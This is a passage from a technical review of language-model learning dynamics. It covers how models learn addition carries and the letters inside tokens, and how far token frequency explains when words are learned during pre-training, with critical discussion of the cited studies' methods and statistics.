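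Different algorithms can also give the same answer to nearly every test problem. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that language models look only one column ahead when they add. In sums of two three-digit numbers, such a model would go wrong only when the next column adds up to 9 and passes on a carry. If it never carried from columns that add up to 9, it would get 91% of random sums exactly right. That is not far above the 87% that Lee and colleagues measured for answers written in the usual order, but similar accuracy is weak evidence of a similar method. Checking whether the errors occur just before columns that add up to 9 would be a better test.

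Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report a more extreme case in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*. They trained models on sums of four- or five-digit numbers and tested them on numbers of up to nine digits. Accuracy approached 100% on the digit positions covered in training and stayed near zero on the highest positions. The models had in effect learned to add the last few digits of each number and ignore the rest. This gives the same answers as real addition on numbers of the trained length, so no accuracy curve on those numbers could reveal the difference.

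Zhao and colleagues ran targeted tests on models that scored above 97% on random sums. On sums within 2 of a multiple of 1,000, where a small mistake can change every digit, accuracy was 98.0% for two numbers and 95.3% for four. On sums with the largest possible carry in every column, it was 99.99% for two numbers and 95.2% for four. The models could handle hard carries, though less reliably when adding four numbers.

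To find what their failed multiplication model was missing, Bai and colleagues compared it with one that had learned the task perfectly. They had trained the successful model on worked solutions, gradually removing the steps. They changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. In the failed model, the middle output digits did not respond properly to the lower input digits that should affect them. A linear readout also recovered each column's running total much more accurately from the successful model's internal state than from the failed model's.

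They then trained a new model without worked solutions but with an extra objective, predicting the running total at each digit. This model learned the middle digits. This supports their diagnosis much more strongly than the flat curves do, because adding the missing quantity as a training target removed the plateau.

Satariyan and colleagues tested whether their model uses a carry once it has one. They chose two problems with the same column sum but different carries into that column, then copied the internal state at one position from the first problem into the second. For one middle column, copying the state just before the final layer made the model write the digit matching the first problem's carry 84% of the time. Because the two problems had the same column sum, the test can't show whether that state holds the carry itself or the column's total including the carry.

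Nearly all of the model's remaining mistakes were in the two middle digits and off by one. A carry that is wrong by one would cause this. The model represents the digits 0 to 9 in order around a circle, so a small error in position could also turn a digit into its neighbour.

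## Spelling inside tokens: when models learn which letters a word contains

The small arithmetic models read and wrote one digit at a time, so researchers could score every digit directly. Most language models work with larger pieces of text. If a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model receives two numbers that identify those entries in its vocabulary but don't contain their letters. To count the r's, the model must have learned that "straw" contains one and "berry" contains two. Per-token accuracy can't show whether it has learned this, because a model can predict "berry" correctly without information about its spelling. Models that read single characters, like the 2015 LSTM, don't have this problem.

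Real tokenisers make this harder by splitting the same word in several ways. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) list 16 variants of "strawberry" that differ in capitals, spaces or punctuation. GPT-4's tokeniser uses 22 distinct tokens to write them all, and a model has to learn the letters in each one.

### How text reveals spelling

Models learn something about spelling from ordinary text, even though it seldom spells words out. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained a small GPT-style model on about 13 billion tokens of web text. They trained a classifier to predict, from a token's embedding alone, whether the token contains a given letter. The classifier was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

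Sato and Sasano altered the text and the tokeniser, and traced this knowledge to several indirect clues. English spelling restricts which letters can follow one another, so one piece of a word helps predict the letters in the next. The tokeniser's rules for joining letters also affect which tokens appear side by side, which provides similar clues. Meaning and grammar help too, since words with related meanings can share letters, as "slip" and "slide" do, and many past-tense verbs end in "-ed". When Sato and Sasano gave every token a random new spelling and used it consistently throughout the text, accuracy fell to 53.8%.

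### Nineteen tasks with invented words

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, removed these clues by training models on invented words. Each word was a random string of four, six or eight letters, and all words in a run had the same length. The vocabulary held between 256 and 32,768 such words, each a single token, plus separate tokens for individual letters, digits and the space.

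The models learned 19 tasks at once. Twelve of them required knowing which letters a word contains. These included removing every "r" from a sentence, swapping letters and writing each word backwards. To remove "r" from "qrtz", the model receives the word as one token and must write "q", "t" and "z" as three separate tokens. Some of the twelve required the reverse, rebuilding whole words from scrambled letters. The other seven tasks only deleted, replaced or reordered whole words, so they served as a control. None of the 19 tasks involved counting.

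The standard model had eight layers and about 10 million parameters, and trained for 750,000 steps with 64 examples each. Every example was a new sentence of 16 words, and every word in the vocabulary was equally likely to appear, so the model could not succeed by memorising sentences.

Exact match on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies or longer words. The models learned the word tasks more easily, and a larger vocabulary delayed that learning less, so the main obstacle was the letters rather than the task format.

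Exact match probably exaggerates the abruptness here too, and it penalises longer words. To reverse a sentence of 16 four-letter words, a model must get 64 letters right; with eight-letter words, it must get 128 right. If it got each letter right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would reverse the shorter sentence perfectly 3.8% of the time and the longer one 0.14% of the time. Longer words can therefore delay the rise in exact-match accuracy even if the model learns each letter equally fast. This can't explain the effect of vocabulary size, which doesn't change the number of letters in the output.

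Cosma and colleagues acknowledge Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to exact match but reply that softer measures shifted at the same points in earlier work. They don't report per-letter accuracy for their own models. Learning looks more gradual in Sato and Sasano's experiment, where a classifier's accuracy on a small BERT-style model rose steadily from 55.2% to 60.8% over 18 checkpoints. The two experiments used different data and tasks, but the difference in scoring could also explain why only Cosma and colleagues saw a jump.

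### Supplying the letters

Cosma and colleagues then gave the model direct access to the letters by adding a one-layer Transformer, with about 1 million parameters, that reads each token's letters and their order. At every layer, the main model can attend to the letters of the current and earlier tokens, but not later ones. The main model still reads and writes whole tokens, so its sequences stay short.

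The table shows the training step at which models began to succeed at the letter tasks, using four-letter words.

| Parameters in the main model | Vocabulary | Standard model | With the letter module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8,192 | Not by step 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 10 million | 16,384 | Not by step 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million | 8,192 | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 45 million | 16,384 | 260,000 | 53,000 |
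| 150 million | 8,192 | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 150 million | 16,384 | 110,000 | 45,000 |

With the module, the smallest model learned about as fast as a standard model 15 times its size. Cosma and colleagues conclude that the module makes learning time independent of vocabulary size. The table doesn't fully support this, because doubling the vocabulary still delayed learning in two of the three models with the module.

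They also trained models on sentences from Wikipedia, using the tokenisers of GPT-2 and Llama 2. The standard model failed to learn which letters its tokens contain, and the module again brought a large improvement.

Rabe and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea in ordinary language-model training. They averaged each token's embedding with a second one built from the token's first 16 bytes (an English letter takes one byte). They compared two 918-million-parameter models trained on the same text in the same order, one with the added spelling and one without. The added spelling raised accuracy at counting a given letter from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%.

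Since both models used the same text and tokeniser, a lack of information about letters very likely caused some of the errors, but it does not account for most of them. The model with the added spelling still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong. Neither model reversed any words correctly, and both usually wrote them forwards.

### The percolation account

To explain why the rise is sudden and why it depends on vocabulary size, Cosma and colleagues borrow a theory from Lubana and colleagues, who had applied it to concepts and their properties. It treats learning as the growth of a network:

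1. Each token is a point on one side of a diagram, and each letter is a point on the other. A line joins a token to every letter it contains, so a complete diagram has about |V| × K lines, where |V| is the number of words and K the number of letters in each.
2. An untrained model has none of these links. As it trains, it acquires them one at a time, and at first they form small, separate groups.
3. Each new link can join two groups. In a random network, there is a critical density of links at which the groups quickly merge into one that contains most of the points. This is called percolation, after the way water suddenly finds a path through a porous material.
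4. According to the theory, the model starts to generalise when it reaches this density, so its accuracy jumps.

The theory predicts that the time before the jump grows with √(|V| × K), so four times as many words should take only twice as long. When Cosma and colleagues divided the training steps by √(|V| × K), the jumps for different vocabulary sizes lined up.

Doubling the vocabulary should multiply the learning time by √2, or 1.41. In the table above, the time rose by factors of 1.44 and 1.36 for the standard models with 45 and 150 million parameters.

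Those figures also bear on the frequency confound, because doubling the vocabulary halves how often each word appears. If each word needed a fixed number of exposures, the learning time would double, but it rose by only about 40%. In the 45-million-parameter model, each word had appeared in the training sentences about 22,500 times by the time of the jump with the smaller vocabulary, and about 16,250 times with the larger one. The model needed fewer exposures per word when it had more words to learn, which suggests that training on some words helped it learn others.

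It is less clear what the model transfers from one word to another. The invented words have random spellings, so knowing the letters of one doesn't help predict the letters of another, however well connected the network is. The model could instead be learning a general way to extract letters from any embedding. This would work for many words at once, so it would also produce a sudden improvement, without percolation.

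The evidence for the theory consists of learning times, and other processes could also produce a square-root pattern. Cosma and colleagues did not measure which links their models had acquired at each checkpoint. The theory requires links to accumulate before the jump, so applying a classifier like Sato and Sasano's to those checkpoints would test it more directly. Without such a test, the data do not establish the conclusion that models learn spellings the same way they learn the properties of concepts.

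### CharBench: counting and locating letters

Experiments with invented words can control the training data, but they don't show which real words models get wrong. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested seven language models on questions about 175,000 strings from a general text collection, with each length from four to ten characters equally represented.

| Task | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
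|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters in a word | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find the first position of a letter | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find the last position of a letter | 32.4% | 63.1% |

Models score much lower on locating a letter than on counting one, but guessing may explain part of the gap because the scores aren't corrected for it. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model can often count correctly by answering "one", whereas a ten-letter word has ten possible positions. Some weaker models also did better when the last occurrence was near the end of the word, as expected if they tended to guess late positions.

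Uzan and Pinter then calculated the correlation between correct answers and properties of the word and its tokens. For counting, the strongest average correlation was with the true count (−0.31), followed by word length (−0.21). The number of tokens had very little correlation (−0.05). For locating, they emphasise the length of the token that contains the letter, which in GPT-4o had the strongest correlation of any property they measured (−0.25 for the first position and −0.26 for the last).

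These correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in whether an answer is right. On average across the seven models, accuracy at finding a letter's first occurrence correlated more strongly with how far into the word the letter was than with token length. Accuracy at finding the last occurrence correlated more strongly with word length than with token length.

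### Newer models

CharBench's scores are out of date, because all the models it tested, including GPT-4o, are from 2025 or earlier. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including several released in 2026. It used four fairly simple tasks: finding the length of a string, checking whether it contains a letter, recognising palindromes and picking the longest of several strings. The models with at least 27 billion parameters scored 90% or more in 25 of 32 cases when the prompt included four worked examples.

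Models still did poorly at locating text by character position. The best one was right only 6.75% of the time when asked to copy the text between two given positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. This is much harder than finding a letter in a ten-letter word, because the model has to keep track of thousands of characters.

The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail elementary questions, but they are not perfectly consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks that include arithmetic, symbol manipulation and questions about images. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest of these consistency scores, as Rojas (2026) reports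 in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Spelling is at most a small part of this exam, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the remaining errors provide little evidence about whether models know the letters inside tokens.

### Word length, token length and frequency

The CharBench correlations do not establish that long tokens cause errors. Suppose a model's accuracy depended only on word length, at 80% for five-letter words and 40% for ten-letter words. Tokens of six or more letters could occur only in the ten-letter words, so accuracy on them would be 40%. Shorter tokens would occur in both, so average accuracy on them would be higher. Token length would then correlate with errors despite having no effect on them.

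Even with equal numbers of words of each length, the correlation still mixes short words with long ones. A better comparison would use words of the same length, with the target letter in the same position, and vary only the length of the token containing that letter.

Word frequency could also hide an effect of token length or create the appearance of one, and Uzan and Pinter did not include it among their correlations. Byte-pair encoding, a widely used method, builds tokens by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring pieces. A ten-letter word that forms a single token is therefore usually common, while the tokeniser splits a rare one into shorter tokens. Across the whole vocabulary, however, short tokens tend to be more common than long ones. It is also unclear whether frequency makes letters easier or harder to recover. Sato and Sasano cite earlier findings that letters are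 easier to recover from the embeddings of rare tokens, the opposite of the usual advantage for common ones.

Sato and Sasano controlled for another effect of length. A long token is more likely than a short one to contain any given letter, so a classifier can do better than chance just by detecting length. Matching the lengths of tokens with and without the letter lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 66.7%. After matching, accuracy was still 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for those of seven or more. Frequency may still contribute to that gap.

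Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings, usually of the same length. Tokenisers split the random strings into shorter pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English. If familiarity were the main factor, the English words should have been easier. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. This is better evidence that long tokens can make letters harder for models to identify, although most comparisons showed no clear difference.

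They also found that when models had to give the length of an English word without first reasoning in writing, accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Words with more tokens are also longer, so word length alone could explain the decline.

The invented words of Cosma and colleagues remove some of these confounds but leave others.

| Possible confound | Does the synthetic design remove it? |
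|---|---|
| Some words are more common than others | Yes within a run, but each word appears less often in a larger vocabulary |
| Meaning, grammar and spelling patterns give clues to letters | Yes, because the spellings are random |
| Ordinary text seldom spells words out | Yes, because the tasks pair tokens with their letters |
| Longer words tend to contain longer tokens | No, because every word is one token and the two lengths are always equal |
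| Longer words require more correct letters in the output | No |

The design therefore provides good evidence that models can be slow to learn spellings even when the data contain direct examples, but it can't separate the effect of long tokens from that of long words. To separate them, the researchers could train models on the same eight-letter words, once as single tokens and once as pairs of four-letter tokens.

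### Errors despite knowing the letters

A model can answer a spelling question wrongly even when it has information about the word's letters. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were one, two and three in equal numbers, so always answering "one" would score 33%. The models scored only slightly higher, and Gemma and Qwen models answered "one" most of the time.

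Yet a simple classifier could recover the correct count from the models' early and middle layers. Datta and colleagues copied internal states between prompts with different answers and found that parts of the last layers lowered the probability of the correct count.

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes an everyday example of a similar failure, from a September 2026 video. ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly, letter by letter, but still insisted that it contained three e's instead of four. An OpenAI employee said that the voice mode was running on an older model, not GPT-6. Better spelling would not have prevented this mistake, because the model had just listed every letter correctly.

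## Words and tokens in language-model pre-training: how much frequency explains

Chang and Bergen measured when four language models learned to predict 611 everyday words, and found that a word's frequency in the training text explained almost all of the differences in when the models learned each word. This result is partly due to their definition of learning, which can count a common word as learned before the model uses any context. Frequency explained less in later studies, which tried other definitions and tracked individual occurrences of tokens.

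### Learning times for 611 words

The words came from a checklist on which parents mark the words that their children say. Two of the models, an LSTM and a version of GPT-2, predicted each word from the text before it. The other two, a bidirectional LSTM and a version of BERT, also used the text after it. The researchers took books and Wikipedia articles with about 850 million tokens, kept some for testing, and measured each word's average surprisal at about 200 checkpoints. A word's learning time was the point in training when its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance to its best value.

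The logarithm of a word's frequency explained 91–94% of the variance in learning time, depending on the model. Adding word length, sentence length, concreteness and part of speech raised this only to 92–95%. In children, frequency explained 1% of the variance, and all five properties together explained 43%. The models' first words included "the", "of" and "she", and their last included "giraffe", "popsicle" and "tuna". Children start with words such as "mommy", "ball" and "woof".

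Frequency can predict learning time just as closely whether or not every word needs the same number of exposures. If every word needs the same number, a word that is a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as long to learn. If learning time instead grows with the square root of rarity, the rarer word takes ten times as long, so the model learns it after a tenth as many exposures. The invented words in *The Strawberry Problem* came closer to the square-root pattern.

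### Common words can pass on frequency alone

In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing gives a surprisal of 15.6 bits. Suppose that a word makes up one in every hundred tokens and that its best surprisal is 3 bits. The cut-off halfway between the two surprisals is then 9.3 bits. A model that ignores the context and always gives the word a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, so it counts as having learned the word.

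A rare word can't pass this way. For each of the four words in the table, context eventually makes the word 12.5 times as probable as its frequency alone would suggest, an improvement of 3.6 bits. The last column shows how much of that improvement the model must achieve before the word counts as learned.

| Frequency | Surprisal from frequency alone | Best surprisal | Cut-off | Share of the improvement needed |
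|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 3.0 bits | 9.3 bits | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 6.3 bits | 11.0 bits | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 9.6 bits | 12.6 bits | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 13.0 bits | 14.3 bits | 64% |

Even if a model learned to use context at the same rate for all four words, this definition would give the two rarer words later learning times. The same problem affects Chang and Bergen's models, which have a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and therefore a chance level of 14.9 bits.

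Real models learn frequencies first. Early in training, many of the 611 curves moved towards the surprisal that frequency alone predicts. For "lollipop", as for the rarest word in the table, that surprisal is higher than the chance level, so the word's surprisal rose at first.

The cut-off doesn't account for the whole effect. Chang and Bergen also tried cut-offs at each tenth of the way from chance to the best surprisal, and nearly every significant effect kept its direction. At nine tenths, the most common word in the table would need 65% of the improvement from context, compared with 93% for the rarest. Common words were still learned first at this cut-off, but they report only the direction of the effects at each cut-off, not their size.

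A fairer definition would measure improvement from the surprisal predicted by frequency alone, instead of from chance. Every word in the table would then need the same improvement of 1.8 bits.

### Other definitions of learning time

Chang and Bergen considered instead using the centre of a fitted S-curve, which needs no baseline for chance, but found that it can fail badly. A fit may match the data with only one end of the S, leaving the rest of the curve far outside the range of the measurements. For the word "for" in the LSTM, the upper end of the fitted curve was at 156,753.5 bits, and its centre was at 10^−9.6 steps, less than a billionth of a step into training.

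They also warn against using a word's best surprisal as a substitute for its learning time, though doing so would let researchers avoid storing checkpoints. The two correlated at 0.88 to 0.92, but mostly because both depend on frequency. Adjusting for frequency lowered the correlation to between 0.22 and 0.46.

A further objection, from Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, is that Chang and Bergen measured each word's surprisal only in places where the word occurs. A model that gives "the" a high probability everywhere does well on this test, even though it has not learned where "the" is impossible. Accuracy by type has the same weakness.

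Ficarra and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on up to 600 million words and also measured each word's surprisal in places where a different word occurs. For a third measure, they compared the model's probabilities with those of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Some curves rose and fell, so they couldn't use a halfway point to decide when a word was learned. Instead, they counted a word as learned once its smoothed curve had nearly stopped changing.

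| What the curve measures | Variance in learning time explained by log-frequency |
|---|---|
| Surprisal where the word occurs | 61% |
| Surprisal where another word occurs | 6% |
| Difference from Llama where the word occurs | 57% |
| Difference from Llama where another word occurs | 1% |

The first row uses the same surprisal as Chang and Bergen but a different definition of learning time, and frequency explains 61% of the variance instead of more than 90%. The smaller training sets probably also contributed to this drop, since Ficarra and colleagues found that learning times were easier to predict in models with more training data.

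The low figures for places where another word occurs are harder to interpret. They could mean that frequency has little to do with learning where a word doesn't belong, or that learning times vary too little between words for any property of the words to predict them well. In the eight words the researchers examined closely, learning times based on this surprisal were all late and very similar, so much of the variation may be noise.

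### A million tokens in context

Averaging over all occurrences of a word hides differences between contexts. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen instead drew a separate curve for each of one million token occurrences in unseen web text. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model five times, each time with different initial weights and data order. Each run lasted a million steps and produced 222 checkpoints, spaced more closely at the start.

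Frequency dominated the text that the models generated early in training. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens they wrote were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of their passages contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, they were mostly writing coherent sentences.

The researchers also compared the models with n-gram models of increasing length. A unigram model uses only each token's frequency, a bigram model also uses the token before, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four. The GPT-2 models' surprisals most resembled the unigram model's at about step 1,000, then those of the bigram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models in turn. The 2015 character LSTM had gone through similar stages.

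Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found these stages in Transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and in two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. At the peak of the unigram stage, a regression on a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the log probabilities that a model gave to words. This share then fell, most in the largest models, but never below half.

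These figures describe a model's predictions at one checkpoint, so they cannot be compared with the share of variance in learning time. They still confirm that a frequency stage is normal, and this stage lets common words pass the halfway cut-off early.

Some of Michaelov and colleagues' models trained on about half a million tokens per step and others on about two million. The models with fewer tokens per step generally reached each stage in fewer steps, so they had trained on less than a quarter as much text by then. The two groups also trained on different text, and other settings may have differed. Exposure counts are therefore safer for comparing tokens within one training run than for comparing separate runs.

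### What agreement between runs can show

Chang, Tu and Bergen's five runs agreed closely. After step 1,000, surprisals from any two runs at the same checkpoint had a correlation above 0.95. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other tokens' curves, and many curves had matching peaks and dips across runs.

Each run used a different order of the data, so a particular batch of text can't explain a sudden improvement at the same step in all five. The researchers conclude that the model can learn some things only after it has learned others. The digit-replacement experiments in *Shattered Compositionality* give direct evidence of such a dependency in arithmetic addition.

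In ordinary text, token frequency alone could produce the same agreement between runs. A shuffled dataset has roughly the same composition throughout, so a token reaches its thousandth occurrence at nearly the same step in every run. If the model needed a thousand exposures to learn that token, all five runs would learn it at about the same time. The agreement rules out chance as the main cause of the learning order, but it doesn't separate difficulty from frequency.

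### Separating frequency from context

A token's 5-gram probability depends partly on its frequency, since common words are more probable in most contexts. In this dataset, the logarithms of the two had a correlation of 0.632. To separate them, Chang, Tu and Bergen used regression on residuals:

1. They fitted a line that predicts a token's 5-gram log-probability from its log-frequency.
2. They subtracted the prediction from the actual value. The remainder, or residual, shows how predictable the token is in its context compared with other tokens of the same frequency.
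3. They predicted each property of the learning curves from log-frequency, then added the residual and recorded how much more variance the regression explained.

The residual is uncorrelated with log-frequency by construction. The analysis therefore attributes everything the two measures share to frequency, just as the 2015 study credited the first oracle with removing every error that a later oracle could also have removed.

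The published shares and the correlation of 0.632 are enough to calculate what the reverse order would give. The table shows both orders. Final surprisal is the average over the last quarter of training, and forgetting is the total amount by which a token's surprisal rose during training.

| Variance explained | Learning time | Final surprisal | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency first | 76.3% | 26.8% | 8.3% |
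| Added by 5-gram probability | 0.1% | 32.5% | 14.9% |
| 5-gram probability first (calculated) | 28% | 59% | 23% |
| Added by frequency (calculated) | 49% | 0.2% | Less than 0.1% |

Frequency appears to explain more than a quarter of the variance in final surprisal when it is entered into the regression first, but it adds almost nothing once 5-gram probability is included. Common tokens end up with low surprisal because they are more predictable in context, and a common token that is unpredictable in its context has no further advantage. The same is true of forgetting.

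For learning time, by contrast, frequency adds 49 percentage points even when it comes second, so it has a strong connection with learning time that short contexts can't explain. Some of this connection still comes from how learning time is defined, because the researchers again used a halfway point between chance, here 15.6 bits, and the best surprisal.

The phrase "in spite of" shows how the definition affects single occurrences. Suppose "of" has a surprisal of about 5 bits from frequency alone and close to zero once the model has learned the phrase. The halfway point is about 7.8 bits, so "of" counts as learned during the frequency stage, before the model knows the phrase.

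The 76.3% for single occurrences is not directly comparable to the 91% to 94% for whole words. Averaging a word over hundreds of contexts removes most of the variation that context causes, so frequency accounts for a larger share of the rest.

Adjusting for frequency can also reverse an apparent effect. Longer words tend to be rarer, so models generally learn them later. But among words of equal frequency, Chang and Bergen found that all four models learned the longer ones earlier. Word length can't be the direct cause, because these models received each word as a single token and had no information about its length. They suggest that short words tend to have more meanings, which makes them harder to predict.

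A regression of this kind cannot show what would happen if a word became more common. Its results also depend on the assumed form of the relationship, usually a straight line, and on which other properties the researchers included. A more direct test is to alter the training text and retrain the model, as Wei and colleagues did with verb forms.

### Tokens that look early because the model never learned them

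In their regression, Chang, Tu and Bergen found that among equally frequent tokens, models learned those with a higher 5-gram probability slightly later, although one would expect predictable tokens to be easier.

The likely reason is that the halfway point depends on the model's own best performance, however poor that is. Suppose a token's surprisal starts at 15.6 bits, dips to 15.0 at step 500, then climbs to 18 and stays there. The halfway point is 15.3 bits, which the curve passes within the first 500 steps. The token therefore gets one of the earliest learning times in the dataset, even though the model ends up worse at predicting it than a model that guesses at random.

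To check this, the researchers looked at the 122 tokens in both the lowest 1% for 5-gram probability and the earliest 1% for learning time. For 89% of them, surprisal reached its minimum within the first 1,000 steps and then rose by more than 2.5 bits. For 96%, it never improved on chance by more than 5%, or about 0.8 bits. These tokens are a tiny part of the million, but the effect they help explain accounts for only 0.1% of the variance.

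A simple precaution is to assign a learning time only to tokens whose surprisal falls by some minimum amount and to count the rest as unlearned, which a fixed threshold does automatically.

### What counts as forgetting

Surprisal often rises for a while in the middle of training. Chang, Tu and Bergen measured this by fitting a curve of 25 straight segments to each token's surprisal over training and adding up the curve's rises to get a forgetting score. If surprisal falls from 15 bits to 8, climbs to 11 and then falls to 5, the score is 3 bits.

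The researchers found 269 tokens that had forgetting scores in the top 5% but were also in the best 5% for final surprisal. For 92% of them, surprisal rose suddenly by more than 2.5 bits and later fell again. Tokens with a low forgetting score and a very poor final surprisal were usually ones the model had never learned. Of 32 such tokens, 78% stayed within 20% of their starting surprisal throughout training.

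The forgetting score also correlated only weakly with learning time (0.14). Later tokens in multi-token words were especially prone to forgetting, even though their final surprisal was low. For example, "lane" had a high score in a second mention of "fastlane", a software tool. Predicting "lane" after "fast" depends on recognising the name from earlier in the passage.

"Forgetting" is a misleading name for some of these rises in surprisal. When a model learns that "lollipop" is rare, its surprisal on "lollipop" goes up, which counts towards the score even though the model's predictions have improved overall. The researchers acknowledge that a rise doesn't always mean a worse model. Ideally, a study of forgetting would compare each rise with the change in surprisal on other tokens in similar contexts, to distinguish lost knowledge from a better estimate of how likely the token is.

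### From token curves to the total loss

A language model's average loss usually falls along a smooth curve close to a power law, in which each doubling of training shrinks the part of the loss above some floor by the same factor. Wang and colleagues argue that this curve is the sum of many short improvements on individual tokens, spread unevenly over training. They tested this in more than a hundred training runs, including one that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese, English, mathematics and code.

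They fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid, to the loss on each token occurrence:

loss at step a ≈ ℓ + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

- τ is the learning time, the step at which half of the drop has happened.
- λ is the sharpness. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 4.4/λ steps.
- Δ is the size of the drop.
- ℓ is the level at which the loss settles afterwards.

For example, with τ = 10,000, λ = 0.001, Δ = 4 and ℓ = 2, the loss starts near 6, passes 4 at step 10,000 and settles near 2. Most of the fall happens between steps 7,800 and 12,200.

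The slope of this curve is a pulse, close to zero except around the learning time. At any step, the average loss falls at a rate equal to the average of all the pulses at that step. Wang and colleagues then replaced each token's pulse with one average pulse, keeping only the tokens' learning times. If the exact shape of each token's improvement mattered, this should have spoiled the match with the measured loss.

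In four small models with 19 million parameters, the reconstruction explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in how fast the loss changed, and it also followed the measured curve closely in the large runs. The models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, so the distribution of learning times, which the researchers call a spectrum, had a long tail. This distribution shaped the total loss curve more than the shapes of the individual curves did.

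Part of the agreement is automatic, because the total loss is the average of the token losses. If the S-curves fit the tokens reasonably well, their average has to fit the total. Using one shared pulse is the real test, but it is not very demanding, because when each pulse is short compared with the whole run, the total depends mainly on the pulses' positions rather than their exact shape.

As expected, when the researchers grouped tokens by frequency, the average learning time was clearly later for the rarer groups. It was also later for tokens that needed a longer context, and for code and reasoning than for books and general web text. These group averages can't be compared with the 76.3% from the regression, because averages can follow a clear trend even if individual tokens vary widely. The comparisons also don't adjust for one another, so tokens in code might come late because they are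 rare in the training mix, because they need long contexts, or both.

Wang and colleagues describe the spectrum as a more fundamental explanation than frequency. But a learning time only measures when the model improved on a token. It can explain why the total loss falls quickly or slowly at a given step, but not why the model learned one token before another.

### What an S-curve assumes

An S-curve describes a token with one main change between two level stretches, but many tokens don't follow this pattern. In the "in spite of" example, surprisal falls by about 10 bits when the model learns how common "of" is, and by another 5 when it learns the phrase. A single S-curve can only fit one of these drops or blur them together. Which drop it fits may depend on the first checkpoint, because measurements that start after the frequency stage include only the second drop.

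The curve is also symmetrical, but its symmetry depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Chang and Bergen fitted S-curves to the logarithm of the training step, so a drop that lasts from step 1,000 to step 100,000 can be centred on step 10,000. On a linear scale, the first half of that drop takes 9,000 steps and the second half takes 90,000, so it looks like a sharp fall followed by a long, gradual decline. An S-curve fitted on a linear scale would match the drop less well and give a different learning time.

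Noise is also a problem, because an S-curve fitted to a flat, noisy series will still have a centre. Wang and colleagues handle some of these cases by separating out unlearned tokens and tokens whose main change happens mostly before or after the period they measured. They also allow curves that rise. They describe the S-curve as a convenient way to find each token's main change, and say they don't claim that tokens follow it exactly.

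*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports the loss on each token for OLMo-2, an open language model, trained on several different amounts of data. The curves for individual tokens were noisy and had no obvious common shape, though a power law fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The loss curve became smooth only when averaged over many tokens.

Both studies attribute the smooth curve to averaging, but they differ on what is being averaged. Wang and colleagues reject power laws for single tokens partly because of example curves, and they chose the larger set of examples, in their appendix, because it showed a clear signal. A direct comparison would fit both shapes to the same tokens at some checkpoints and test the fits on the rest. Other researchers could now do this with the million token curves that Wang and colleagues have published.

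The disagreement affects what a learning time means. The centre of the S-curve marks when a token improved if the improvement was abrupt, but if the token improves slowly throughout training, the centre only summarises the curve, and a longer training run could move it.

### Changing the training mix

Wang and colleagues also used learning times to speed up training. They trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens. They ranked text samples by the share of their tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the high-ranking samples and fewer of the low-ranking ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix. A second version, which kept adjusting the mix by predicting how much the loss on each sample would fall, reached the same loss about 1.12 times as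 fast.

The gain shows that the measured learning times contain useful information, but not that they capture something other than frequency, because giving a sample more weight also makes its tokens more frequent. A mix chosen by token frequency alone would be a helpful comparison.

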